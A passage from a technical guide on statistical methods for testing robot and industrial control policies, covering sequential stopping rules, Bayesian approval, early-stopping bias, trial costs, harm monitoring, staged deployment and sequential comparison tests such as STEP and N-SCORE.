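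E-processes also let labs combine results by multiplying their scores. If one lab sees 20 straight successes, its score is 5.5. If a second lab independently tests the same policy and sees 18 straight successes, its score is 4.6. Neither lab could approve the policy alone, but the product is about 25, which is above the required 20. The combined score is valid even if the second lab decided to run its trials because the first lab's results were encouraging.

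A tester who needs a range for the success rate can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every trial. With 95% confidence, all of these intervals contain the true rate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct one by running a separate bet against every possible average m. If a trial's score is x, the bettor's money in that game is multiplied by

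1 + λ(x − m),

where the bettor chooses λ from the earlier results. The interval contains every m whose bettor has not yet reached 1/α. This works for partial credit as well as for success or failure, as long as scores lie between 0 and 1. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that their intervals were much narrower than those from Hoeffding's inequality when scores vary little.

When each trial is scored as a success or failure, one simple version spreads its bets evenly over all success rates from 0 to 100%. After 45 successes in 50 trials, its 95% interval runs from 71% to 98%, while the exact interval for a test fixed at 50 trials runs from 78% to 97%. The first interval is wider because it remains valid even if the tester checks the results after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same betting approach to compare two robot policies scored with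 partial credit.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProCerDCL*, used these intervals in a rule that allows an "inconclusive" result. They used it to check how often converting a neural network for faster execution changes its predictions on slightly altered inputs. The rule accepts the conversion when the upper bound on this rate is at or below a tolerance, and rejects it when the lower bound exceeds the tolerance plus a margin. If neither happens before a cap is reached, the result is inconclusive. Across 840 checks with a tolerance of one in 1,000, the rule gave 817 acceptances, 4 rejections and 19 inconclusive results. Someone testing a robot could use the same three outcomes to distinguish a policy that fell short of the pass mark from one that needed more trials.

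### Stopping on a Bayesian probability

A tester may prefer to stop when the policy is probably good enough. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, calculate this probability after every trial. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution of the success rate is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), and

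q = P(success rate ≥ 95% | results so far).

The tester approves the policy if q is at least 95%, rejects it if q is at most 5%, and otherwise runs another trial. The tester makes no decision before trial 30, and the test ends at trial 100.

Jiang and Yang tried this rule on controllers for a simplified simulated aircraft. A landing succeeded only if the aircraft touched down near the target, on both legs, with its speed and pitch within limits. The controllers were trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and the test covered ten saved versions of the PPO controller and two of the SAC controller. The rule rejected eight PPO versions after 30 to 32 trials and left the other two undecided after 100. It rejected the earlier SAC version at trial 30 and approved the later one. The 11 versions it did not approve took 474 trials in total, compared with 1,100 if each had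 been tested 100 times.

The rule was also stricter than comparing the observed success rate with the required rate. The last PPO version landed safely in 95.7% of trials, slightly above the required rate, but q was only 57%.

The paper reports that the later SAC version passed at trial 74, which is impossible under the stated rule. With no failures, q first reaches 95% at trial 58, and with one failure, at trial 92. With two, it stays below 95% through trial 100. At trial 74 with one failure, q would be about 89%. The controller's final success rate of 99% and q of 96.45% match one failure in 100 trials, so it would have passed at trial 58 if the failure came after that, and at trial 92 otherwise.

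These two approval points also make it possible to calculate the false approval rate. A policy that succeeds exactly 95% of the time passes if its first 58 trials succeed, or if it fails once in those 58 and then succeeds in every trial up to the 92nd:

0.95⁵⁸ + 58 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹¹ ≈ 5.1% + 2.7% = 7.8%.

The 95% threshold on q therefore does not limit false approvals to 5%. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they did not measure the false approval rate through repeated simulations.

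A Bayesian would reply that 7.8% is the share of borderline policies that pass, while q concerns the share of passing policies that are good enough. If the success rates of the policies under test were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 5% of the approved ones would fall below the mark, no matter how often the tester checked the results. Ramdas and colleagues agree that planned looks do not affect Bayesian inference when the prior expresses the statistician's actual beliefs before seeing any data, but problems arise when the prior is a convenient default.

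The uniform prior is a default, and the success rates of a developer's candidates may be distributed very differently. Suppose 90% of the candidates succeed in 94% of trials and the other 10% succeed in 99%. The rule approves 4% of the first group and 79% of the second. Because the first group is nine times as large, 31% of the approved policies are below the mark, even though q was at least 95% for each of them.

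A tester can keep the Bayesian calculation and still control false approvals by working out the whole rule's false approval rate before using it. *Developing a Bayesian hierarchical model for a prospective individual patient data meta-analysis* does this for a medical study with nine looks at the data, by simulating treatments with no effect and adding up the probabilities of stopping for success at each look. For the landing rule, raising the threshold on q from 95% to 97% leaves only one approval point, 68 trials without a failure, and lowers the false approval rate at the mark to 3.1%. But it also lowers the chance of approving a policy that succeeds 98% of the time from 49% to 25%.

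The prior can also guide the bets in an e-process. If the tester spreads the bets evenly over success rates from 95% to 100%, the score is a Bayes factor against a rate of exactly 95%. Ville's inequality then guarantees the 5% limit at every stopping time, but the policy needs 88 straight successes instead of 58.

### Why early results look too good

An early approval can be correct and still overestimate the success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time. It passes Wald's test for 90% against 98% about half the time, and its observed success rate in those passes averages 98%, because a lucky run of successes both ends the test and raises the observed rate. When the same policy passes the fixed 76-trial test, its observed rate averages 97%. Counting only the tests that a policy passes therefore inflates the estimate even without early stopping, but early stopping inflates it further.

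The best evidence on how early stopping affects estimates of benefit comes from medicine. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 clinical trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that were not stopped early. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. For example, if the other trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped ones would typically show about 43%. The difference was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 bad outcomes, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

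Other statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that trials stop early because their results are good, so Bassler and colleagues had grouped the trials by outcome before comparing their outcomes. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that an implausibly large effect should be corrected by shrinking it towards the values that other studies suggest are likely. In reply, Guyatt, Bassler and Montori noted that the ratio was still 0.85 when they included the stopped trials in the comparison group. They argued that stopped trials substantially overestimate the benefit on average, whichever comparison is used.

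Simulation avoids the dispute because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials with one interim look and a strict O'Brien-Fleming threshold. About 5% stopped early, and in those the true reduction in risk was roughly two thirds of the observed one. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points for successful trials that ran to their planned end without a look. Stricter thresholds reduced the overestimate only a little. It depended mainly on the number of bad outcomes, and about 250 were needed to keep it below 5 points.

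These figures depend on how effective new drugs usually are, so they don't apply directly to robots. But a robot test that stops after 34 straight successes gives an estimated success rate of 100%, which is plainly too high.

The tester can correct the estimate by taking the stopping rule into account. To do this, the tester ranks approvals by how early they come, then finds the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur half the time. If Wald's test approves the policy at trial 34 with no failures, that rate satisfies p³⁴ = 0.5, so the corrected estimate is 98.0% instead of 100%. If it approves at trial 54 with one failure, the corrected estimate is 96.6% instead of 98.1%. The success rate at which such a result would occur 5% of the time is a 95% lower bound. For the approval at trial 54, this bound is 90.5%, while the usual formula for a fixed number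 of trials gives 91.5%.

The tester can correct the estimate further by using evidence from similar policies. Suppose a team's earlier policies had an average success rate of 90%, and the tester gives that history the weight of ten trials. After 34 successes in 34 trials, the estimate becomes (34 + 9) / (34 + 10), or 97.7%. The weight is a judgement, so the tester should choose it before the test.

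The simplest correction is to run more trials after the approval and estimate the success rate from those alone. Because the number of additional trials does not depend on their results, the estimate is unbiased. The approval stands unless these trials reveal a problem serious enough to justify a new test.

### When to stop for success and when to give up

The tester can stop for success only if they chose the stopping rule before the first trial and the evidence has crossed its threshold. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting randomised clinical trials, likewise calls for the trial protocol to set out how the analysis will adjust for repeated looks at the data. Only an e-process or a confidence sequence lets the tester leave the stopping time open, and the tester must still fix the pass mark, the error rate and the betting method in advance.

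The order of the test conditions matters too. If the first 34 trials all take place in bright light and testing stops before the dim ones, the results support approving the policy only for bright light. Randomizing the order prevents this, because the trials completed at any point are then a random sample of the planned conditions.

Scoring has to be final before the tester stops. After 34 straight successes, Λ is 18.1, but if a second scorer changes one success to a failure, Λ drops to 3.3 and the approval no longer holds. The tester must also check any separate safety limit. With no collisions in 34 trials, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is still 8.4%, so a policy that has passed on success rate may need many more trials to pass on safety.

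A tester has much more freedom to stop for futility, meaning that the policy is unlikely to pass. Fischer and Ramdas note that such a stop can never raise the false approval rate, although it may reduce power. The tester can therefore end the test at any time without passing the policy, whether because the policy is doing badly, the trials cost too much or the robot is damaging things.

To decide whether to give up, the tester can calculate the probability that the policy would pass if the test continued. Suppose it has failed three of the first 20 trials in the 76-trial plan, so it must succeed in all of the remaining 56. It would have a 32% chance of doing so if its true success rate were 98%, but three failures in 20 trials make a rate that high unlikely. Starting from a uniform prior, updating it on the 20 results and averaging over all success rates gives a chance of only 0.4%. Unless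 the tester had strong earlier evidence that the policy was good, it makes sense to stop.

A tester who continues after a futility warning needs an approval threshold that doesn't rely on stopping there, such as 1/α for an e-process. Wald's threshold of 18 relies on the tester rejecting policies at the lower boundary. Without those rejections, the guaranteed limit on the false-approval rate rises to 1/18, or 5.6%. If the developer retrains a policy after a futility stop, the new version's score starts again at 1, and the attempts must share the total error rate, as after any failed test.

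## The cost and harm of trials

The number of trials a tester can run depends on the cost of each one, including any damage a bad policy does before the tester finds out it is bad.

### What a trial costs

In most robot tests, the largest routine cost is the operator's time. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that the total time spent running the robot, placing and resetting objects, watching trials and recording results grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials. *XPolicyLab* (2026) concludes that the cost of physical trials now limits progress more than the cost of simulation does.

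Automation removes most of this labour. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) compared manual testing with a system that generates a new task for the scene left by the last trial and scores the video with a vision-language model. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot that resets its own scene with a second learned policy and calls a person only when it gets stuck. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), people still reset and scored every trial, but each operator supervised three low-cost robot cells at once.

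| Test | Trials per hour, one robot | Operator's active time per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues, manual | 14.8 | 4 hours |
| Sandhu and colleagues, automated | 23.0 | 5 minutes |
| *AutoEval* | 35 | under 1 minute |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | not reported | 17 minutes |
| *RoboDojo* | 53 | not reported |

The *ArmnetBench* figure is an estimate made after the test, and it leaves out time spent just watching. The *RoboDojo* figure comes from 180 trials that took 202 minutes, including resets.

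At $40 an hour, active labour costs $1.60 per trial in the manual test and about 3 cents in the automated one. But breaking a $500 gripper once every 50 trials would add an average of $10 per trial, with or without automation. An *AutoEval* cell also takes one to three hours of human work to set up for a new task, as much as 25 to 75 manual trials at the rate Sandhu and colleagues measured. Their automatic scorer agreed with people on 90.7% of individual criteria and tended to give too much credit, so it would be a poor basis for approving a policy against a 95% pass mark.

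Wear costs money, and both wear and overheating can distort the results. Over the 2,520 trials in *ArmnetBench*, a carton and some velcro fastenings wore down, which may have changed the difficulty of the tasks. In *AutoEval*, one policy's scores fell after about eight hours of continuous running, apparently because the motors overheated. The operators now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

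In an industrial plant, the efficiency lost during a trial can matter less than the risk of an accident. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate that raising the combustion efficiency of a 600-megawatt coal unit by 0.5% saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year, or about half a ton an hour. An hour's trial of a policy that lowered efficiency by the same amount would waste about half a ton. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) lists breaches of service requirements and unsafe temperatures among the risks of using a learned cooling policy in a live data centre.

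*Physical AI* recommends counting failed attempts and support costs, such as maintenance and human takeovers, when calculating the cost per success. If 100 trials cost $1,000 in all and 40 succeed, each success costs $25.

### When another trial is worth its cost

A tester should continue if, for some number n of further trials,

Running n more trials is worthwhile when they would reduce the expected loss from the tester's decision by more than the expected cost of the trials.

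The loss here is the cost of a wrong decision, averaged over the success rates the policy might have.

Suppose a policy earns $1,000 for every percentage point its success rate is above 80% and loses $1,000 for every point below. Each trial costs $20. The tester starts with a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), so after s successes and f failures the expected success rate is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2). Approving the policy makes sense when this expected rate is above 80%.

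Without any trials, the expected rate is 50% and the tester rejects the policy. This decision has a 20% chance of being a mistake, and when it is, the lost profit averages $10,000. The expected loss is therefore $2,000, so no test that costs more can be worthwhile.

| Trials planned | Expected loss from a wrong decision | Cost of trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| 1 | $2,000 | $20 | $2,020 |
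| 4 | $1,333 | $80 | $1,413 |
| 10 | $636 | $200 | $836 |
| 16 | $431 | $320 | $751 |
| 50 | $152 | $1,000 | $1,152 |

A tester who looks only one trial ahead would never start. One success raises the expected success rate to 67%, still below 80%, so a single trial cannot change the decision and seems worthless. Approval becomes worthwhile only after four straight successes. The tester can avoid this mistake by valuing whole blocks of trials, as in the table, or by starting from the longest test the budget allows and working backwards to find the best choice after every possible result.

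Under the 16-trial plan, a policy passes if it fails no more than two trials. If the tester stops as soon as the result is settled, the plan takes 7.5 trials on average, and the total cost falls to about $580.

The best plan changes when failures damage equipment. If each failure also causes $600 of damage, the 16-trial plan costs about $2,160 on average, because it averages 2.6 failures even when the tester stops early. That is worse than rejecting the policy untested. A plan that rejects at the first failure and approves after seven straight successes averages 0.9 failures and costs about $1,470.

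None of these plans limits false approvals to 5%. A policy that succeeds exactly 80% of the time passes the 16-trial plan 35% of the time. Approving it causes no net loss in this example because 80% is the break-even point. A tester who has promised a 5% limit can still use the calculation to decide when to stop for futility.

### Stopping for harm

A policy can also do damage while its success rate looks acceptable, so the tester needs a second running score for harm. Suppose a collision rate of 1% is tolerable and 10% is dangerous. The score is the likelihood ratio of the dangerous rate to the tolerable one, and it starts at 1. Each collision multiplies it by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10, and each trial without one multiplies it by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. The tester pauses the trials when the score reaches a threshold.

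A threshold of 20 for approving a policy limits errors to 5%. The threshold for harm should be looser, because a missed alarm can lead to more collisions, while a false alarm usually leads only to an inspection. The figures below are for a test of up to 50 trials.

| Threshold for pausing | False alarms, 1% policy | Alarms, 10% policy | Average collisions before the alarm or trial 50, 10% policy |
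|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 94% | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2% | 86% | 2.3 |

With a threshold of 5, one collision in the first eight trials is enough to pause the test, while a threshold of 20 requires at least two. If a collision costs $5,000 and an unnecessary pause costs $500, the threshold of 5 is cheaper as long as more than about 1% of the policies tested are as dangerous as the 10% policy.

The tester can compute both scores from the same trials, and approves the policy when the approval score crosses its threshold and no harm alarm is unresolved. The harm monitor can only prevent approvals, so it does not raise the false approval rate. But if every alarm ended the test, an alarm threshold of 5 could lower the chance of approving a good policy by up to 10 percentage points. It is better to pause the test after an alarm and inspect the system. If the inspection finds a loose camera, the tester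 can repair it and begin a new test, but if the policy caused the collisions, the test ends.

A policy that raises no alarm may still be dangerous, since 6% of the dangerous policies in this example get through 50 trials without one. The score also reacts slowly after a long run without collisions. After 50 such trials, it is down to 0.0085 and would need three collisions in quick succession to reach 5. The tester should therefore restart it at 1 whenever the conditions change, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Some events, such as an injury, should stop the test immediately, whatever the score.

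### Staged exposure

Testers can limit the damage from an untried policy by giving it control gradually.

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The policy receives live data, but the old controller acts | Software crashes, delays, impossible commands, disagreements with the old controller | What the policy's own actions would lead to |
| A person supervises and can take over | Success with supervision, and how often the person has to step in | Success without supervision |
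| The policy runs alone within narrow limits | Performance inside those limits | Performance outside them |
| Wider use | Performance in the conditions met so far | Rare failures and conditions not yet met |

The first stage, often called shadow mode, is like validation error in that it does not show how a policy would respond to conditions caused by its own actions. Suppose a cooling policy keeps recommending slightly less airflow than the old controller provides. The old controller is still running the fans, so the room never warms up, and the tester does not learn how the policy would respond to the heat it would have caused.

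Testers can set narrow limits on a policy's speed, force, workspace or the amount of equipment it controls. Sandhu and colleagues used force and speed thresholds, exclusion zones and acrylic barriers that kept objects within reach. Curcio and colleagues choose the limits in simulation. They train the policy on a small region of starting states until it passes their zero-failure check there, then enlarge the region and repeat. For a drone, the final region was 224 times as large as the one they could certify mathematically. On real hardware, policies from the end of this process coped better than those from its first stage, so the size of the verified region may help testers decide which policy to try first.

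The results of one stage can set the length of the next. If 29 trials produce no collisions, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 10%. A factory willing to accept three expected collisions per stage can then run about 30 more trials. If those also produce no collisions, the upper limit falls to about 5% and the factory can run about 60 more. Each stage can be about as long as all the earlier ones together, but only while the operating limits stay the same, because 30 slow trials don't give an upper limit on the collision rate at full speed.

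### When a safety controller steps in

A safety controller overrides the policy or ends the trial when it predicts danger, so the test measures the policy and the safety controller together. Suppose 100 trials produce 80 successes, 5 failures and 15 trials that the safety controller cut short. The combined system succeeds 80% of the time, which is the relevant figure if the safety controller will stay in place. The policy alone might have succeeded in anywhere from 80 to 95 trials. If there were no collisions, the safety controller may have prevented them.

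Stopping a trial early can also bias the score in the policy's favor. If the score is the energy used, a trial that ends after 10 of its planned 50 minutes may look five times as efficient as a complete one. The tester should compare energy per hour and include the energy the backup controller uses to recover in the policy's total.

Rerunning difficult trials can also hide harm. When a robot's motors fail after a hard impact, *AutoEval* repeats the trial and leaves the failed attempt out of the success rate. That is reasonable if the motors are at fault, but it inflates the success rate of a policy that keeps hitting things. The system's reports list motor resets separately, so a user can check for this. Under the scoring rules described earlier, an impact caused by the policy would count as a failure.

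### Offline-trained controllers in real plants

Some of the longest real-world tests of controllers trained from logs have been on cooling systems and power stations. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested one for about three months at each of two sites, on the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. They alternated the learned and existing controllers daily, excluded the first two hours after each switch, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

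The learned controller had several safeguards. Every five minutes, it considered about 100,000 possible actions, all within 59 fixed constraints, and discarded those it predicted would break any of 24 limits on sensor readings. The building's own control system could still change an unsafe command. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the learned controller handed control back when it had no safe action available.

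Alternating days makes this a strong comparison, but Luo and colleagues retrained the controller every day, including on data from its own operation, and the measured savings grew during the test. The 9% and 13% savings therefore come from a controller that kept learning, and a fixed policy trained only on the original logs may have saved less. The system recorded about 300 samples a day, but neighbouring samples share the same weather and demand, and each controller ran for only about 45 days, so there are far fewer independent observations than samples.

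The evidence from coal plants is weaker. Zhan and colleagues installed DeepThermal at four power stations in China, where it recommended settings and operators applied them. In six published tests at two of the stations, each lasting about one to two hours, the largest rise in combustion efficiency above its starting value ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. No test included a period under normal control for comparison, and taking the highest value exaggerates the gain. If efficiency had varied randomly around a constant level with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would have been about 0.23 points above the first on average. Exhaust temperature and other signs of incomplete combustion also improved, which makes some real benefit more likely. But because operators chose how to apply each recommendation, the tests can't show what the policy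 would have done alone.

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) let their policy directly set the fan speeds and water valves of air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre. The operator first allowed the policy to control 4 units in each room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. Over more than 2,000 hours, the policy reduced the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14% to 21% and never broke a temperature limit.

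Some of these comparisons are stronger than others. In one room, the policy and the old controller each ran for 14 days in succession, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. The largest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing runs in October and November with a baseline from May, although a check on consecutive days that autumn also showed a clear drop.

The safety record is also limited evidence. If the hours were independent, 2,000 hours without a violation would show with 95% confidence that violations occur less than once in about 670 hours. That rate still allows up to about 13 violations a year, and the real evidence is weaker because neighbouring hours are not independent.

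The team could not try riskier methods in the data centre, so it built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, and ran each method there for six hours at each of three server loads. Two of the competing learned controllers used little energy but let the room get too warm. This harmed no customer's servers, but the test room was also easier to cool than the real ones, so a good result there could not replace tests in the data centre.

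### Collecting evaluation data under a safety constraint

A tester can sometimes measure a new policy better by running a different behaviour policy that tries the most informative actions more often, then reweighting the results. Without a safety constraint, however, the actions it favours may also be the most dangerous.

Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, require data collection to stay close to the performance of a trusted baseline. If V₀ is the baseline's expected score per trial and η the tolerated loss, then after every trial k

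(total expected score so far) ≥ (1 − η) · k · V₀.

The score can be the return or a separate safety measure, where higher is better. Suppose the baseline packs 100 boxes per trial and η is 10%. Nine baseline trials pack 900 boxes, 90 more than the required 810, which is just enough to allow one trial that packs nothing.

SaVeR tracks this surplus using cautious lower estimates of the score. When the surplus is negative, it runs the baseline. Otherwise it explores for a limited number of early trials and then uses the behaviour policy that it estimates will reduce the error fastest. Mukherjee and colleagues compare its mean squared error with that of an ideal safe method that is given the variance of each reward. With n samples, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. Earlier work on simpler problems found a rate of 1/n for running the target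 policy itself. Four times as much data cuts the gap to an eighth at the first rate and to a quarter at the second. In simulations, SaVeR reduced the error faster than the alternatives and kept to the constraint.

The guarantee requires a small, finite set of states and actions, known probabilities of moving between states, and a deterministic baseline whose expected score is known. A robot working from camera images meets few of these conditions. Mukherjee and colleagues also proved that in some problems even the ideal method can't both collect data efficiently and stay safe. Because the constraint applies to a running total of expected scores, it permits an occasional disastrous trial if the other trials make up for it.

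Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the behaviour policy with the policy under test instead of a baseline. They minimise the variance of the reweighted estimate subject to

(expected cost of the behaviour policy) ≤ (1 + ε) · (expected cost of the policy under test).

The method provably gives an estimate that is correct on average and has variance no higher than running the tested policy directly would give. It does not need a model of how the environment moves between states, and it can learn the behaviour policy from logged data. In experiments with ε = 0, it reduced both variance and cost.

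The saving depends on whether the informative actions are also the harmful ones. Suppose a policy uses a fast lift in 10% of trials, and these trials account for nearly all the damage and nearly all the variation in its score. With ε = 0, the behaviour policy can't use the fast lift in more than 10% of trials, so the variance hardly falls. With ε = 1, it can use the fast lift in 20% of trials, and the tester needs about half as many trials for the same precision. But the total number of fast lifts stays about the same, so the test saves time without reducing the expected damage.

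The limit is also relative to a policy that nobody has tried. If that policy would break a gripper in 50% of its trials, a behaviour policy that does the same satisfies the constraint with ε = 0. The tester has to estimate rewards and costs from the logs before the first trial, and those estimates are least reliable for actions the logs don't contain. A robot using this method would therefore still need hard limits on force and speed, and a harm monitor that can stop the test.

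## Comparing a new policy with the one in use

A factory with a working controller should replace it only if the new policy is better. If p₀ is the success rate of the controller in use and p₁ that of the new policy, the two hypotheses are

- null hypothesis: p₁ ≤ p₀ (the new policy is no better),
- alternative: p₁ > p₀ (the new policy is better).

A false approval now means declaring the new policy better when it is not.

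### Why two unknown rates are harder than one

In a test against a pass mark of 90%, false approval is most likely when the policy's success rate is exactly 90%, so the tester only has to control the error at that rate. When two policies are compared, they can be equally good at any rate from 0 to 100%, and luck produces larger gaps at some rates than at others. Suppose each policy gets 20 trials. The chance that the new one finishes at least five successes ahead is 7.7% if both have a true success rate of 50%, but 0.1% if both have a true rate of 95%. The tester doesn't know the true rates, so the test has to stay within its error limit whatever rate the two policies share.

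The old controller's results also vary by chance, which increases the number of trials needed. A factory with thousands of logged runs of that controller can treat p₀ as known, and so test the new policy against a fixed mark, only if nothing has changed since those runs. For example, the earlier results of the shirt-folding policy that stopped working after a lab was reorganised would have been a very misleading baseline. It is safer to run the old controller again, alternating with the new one.

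Alternating also helps make every trial an independent draw from the same conditions, which all the tests in this section assume. Badithela and colleagues looked for gradual drift in the hardware results of 34 robot policies and found no significant evidence of it. Such a check can miss small changes, but the result suggests that careful testers can come close to meeting the assumption.

### Rereading a fixed-size test

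Barnard's test, published in 1947, is a standard way to compare two policies' success counts after a fixed number of trials. Its error guarantee holds for any success rate the two policies might share, if the tester checks the result only once.

Snyder and colleagues simulated what happens when a tester recalculates the Barnard test after every trial. For each of 45 pairs of success rates, they simulated 400 comparisons of two equally good policies, using a success rate at which a false result was especially likely. With up to 500 trials per policy, the repeated Barnard test exceeded its 5% error limit, while three tests designed for repeated checking stayed within it.

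Dividing the 5% equally among all the looks makes Barnard's test valid again. But with 100 looks, each gets only 0.05%, and the test detected real differences much less often than the sequential tests did.

### How STEP decides when to stop

STEP, the test Snyder and colleagues designed for this problem, computes a complete stopping rule before the first trial. The tester chooses the error limit α and the maximum number of trials per policy, N_max. The calculation then has three parts.

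The first is a compact record of the results, which the paper calls the state. After n trials of each policy, the state consists of n and each policy's number of successes, because the order of the results doesn't matter. After 50 trials of each policy, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 possible states, few enough for a computer to consider every one.

The second is an error budget, which Snyder and colleagues release evenly, so each trial adds α / N_max. With α = 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, that is 0.1% per trial. An early stop can use only the budget released so far, and the rest remains for comparisons that take longer.

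The third is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For each state j at trial n, it chooses a probability wⱼ of stopping and declaring the new policy better. It solves

maximise Σ wⱼ, with every wⱼ between 0 and 1,

subject to Σ Pⱼ(p) · wⱼ ≤ n · α / N_max for every common success rate p.

Here Pⱼ(p) is the probability of reaching state j if both policies succeed at rate p, given the stopping rule for earlier trials. In practice the program checks about 100 values of p. It favours states that equally good policies would rarely reach, because stopping there uses little of the budget. It then repeats the calculation for the next trial. During the test, the tester only has to look up the current state. If wⱼ is between 0 and 1, the tester uses a random draw to decide whether to stop.

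The budget limits how early a test can stop. If two policies are equally good, the probability that the new one succeeds and the old one fails in each of the first four trials is at most 0.25⁴, or 0.39%. With a maximum of 50 trials, the budget released by then is 0.4%, so a rule that had used none of it earlier could stop. With a maximum of 500, the budget released by then is only 0.04%, and the same pattern would have to continue through the sixth trial before the rule could stop.

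To test whether the old policy is better, the tester can run the same calculation with the policies swapped. Badithela and colleagues point out that running both tests at error rate α allows a total error rate of up to 2α if the success rates are exactly equal. They consider exact equality very unlikely and don't correct for it, but a tester who wants to keep the total at or below α even in that case can run each test at α/2. A factory that will keep its old controller unless the new one proves better needs only one test, at the full α.

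### STEP on real robots

Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded trials to see when STEP would have stopped. One comparison was between the two versions of the towel-folding policy. The other was between the spill-cleaning policy's results with unfamiliar and familiar objects. This second comparison is between two sets of conditions instead of two policies, but the statistics are the same.

| Comparison | Maximum trials per policy | Trials per policy when STEP stopped | Average in 400 simulated repeats |
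|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, 56% against 92% | 50 | 19 | 19 |
| Towel, 56% against 92% | 200 | 21 | 24 |
| Towel, 56% against 92% | 500 | 23 | 28 |
| Spill, 28% against 80% | 50 | 8 | 14 |
| Spill, 28% against 80% | 200 | 9 | 18 |
| Spill, 28% against 80% | 500 | 13 | 21 |

The last column uses simulated results with the same success rates. That column is a better guide for planning, because each recorded test is only one sequence of results and the spill test happened to separate the two conditions unusually fast. The recorded trials also reused a few starting arrangements, so the 5% limit doesn't strictly apply to claims about other arrangements.

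Smaller differences in success rate required far more trials. Snyder and colleagues ran two pretrained policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on a robot arm that had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen. Octo succeeded in 68% of 100 trials when distracting objects were present one time in five, and in 59% when they were present two times in five. OpenVLA succeeded in 76% with distracting objects present one time in five. Neither STEP nor the other sequential tests reached a decision when comparing Octo's two success rates, or when comparing Octo with OpenVLA at the lower rate of distraction. The lead sometimes changed as the results came in.

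If the true success rates equaled these observed rates, 200 trials per policy would give only about a 50% chance of a decision, and a 75% chance would take nearly 400. These figures come from a test designed with both success rates known in advance, so no real test could do much better. An earlier set of carrot trials, in which a fault kept the policies' wrist rotations from reaching the robot, had an intermediate gap, with success rates of 61% and 83%. STEP would have stopped that comparison after 61 trials per policy.

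In simulation, Snyder and colleagues compared STEP with two older sequential tests. Lai's test uses an approximation that is most accurate for large samples and success rates near 50%. Turner and Grünwald's test is anytime-valid and has no maximum length. The researchers used a 1% error limit for all three tests and capped STEP and Lai's test at 500 trials per policy.

| Simulated task | Success rates | STEP | Lai | Turner and Grünwald |
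|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8% and 39% | 36 | 36 | 33 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40% and 56% | 131 | 125 | 192 |
| Stack cubes | 0% and 3% | 225 | 417 | 329 |

When the gap between the two policies was large, the choice of test made little difference. STEP's advantage was greatest on the cube task, where one policy never succeeded and the other rarely did. Over all three tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, 32% fewer than Lai's test and 29% fewer than Turner and Grünwald's.

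### N-SCORE and scores other than success

STEP works only with success or failure. For *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues developed N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It keeps one running number, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, the tester updates it:

X ← X · (1 + ξ · (new score − old score)),

where ξ is a number from 0 to 1 chosen before the pair is run. The tester declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% error limit. X is an e-process, like the betting scores used earlier for a single policy, with ξ as the share of the money staked on the new policy.

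With success-or-failure scores and ξ = 0.5, X is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does. If both succeed or both fail, X stays the same. Ignoring ties, seven wins in a row for the new policy bring X to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, past 20. A win and a loss together multiply X by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so they don't cancel.

| Losses for the new policy | Wins needed (ξ = 0.5) |
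|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

At the towel policies' success rates, about 40% of pairs would be wins and 4% losses, so X would reach 20 after roughly 22 pairs. If the old policy succeeded 59% of the time and the new one 68%, 28% of pairs would be wins and 19% losses. With ξ = 0.5, X would shrink by about 2% per pair, even though the new policy is better. The best fixed ξ is about 0.19, and even with that value X would take around 340 pairs to reach 20.

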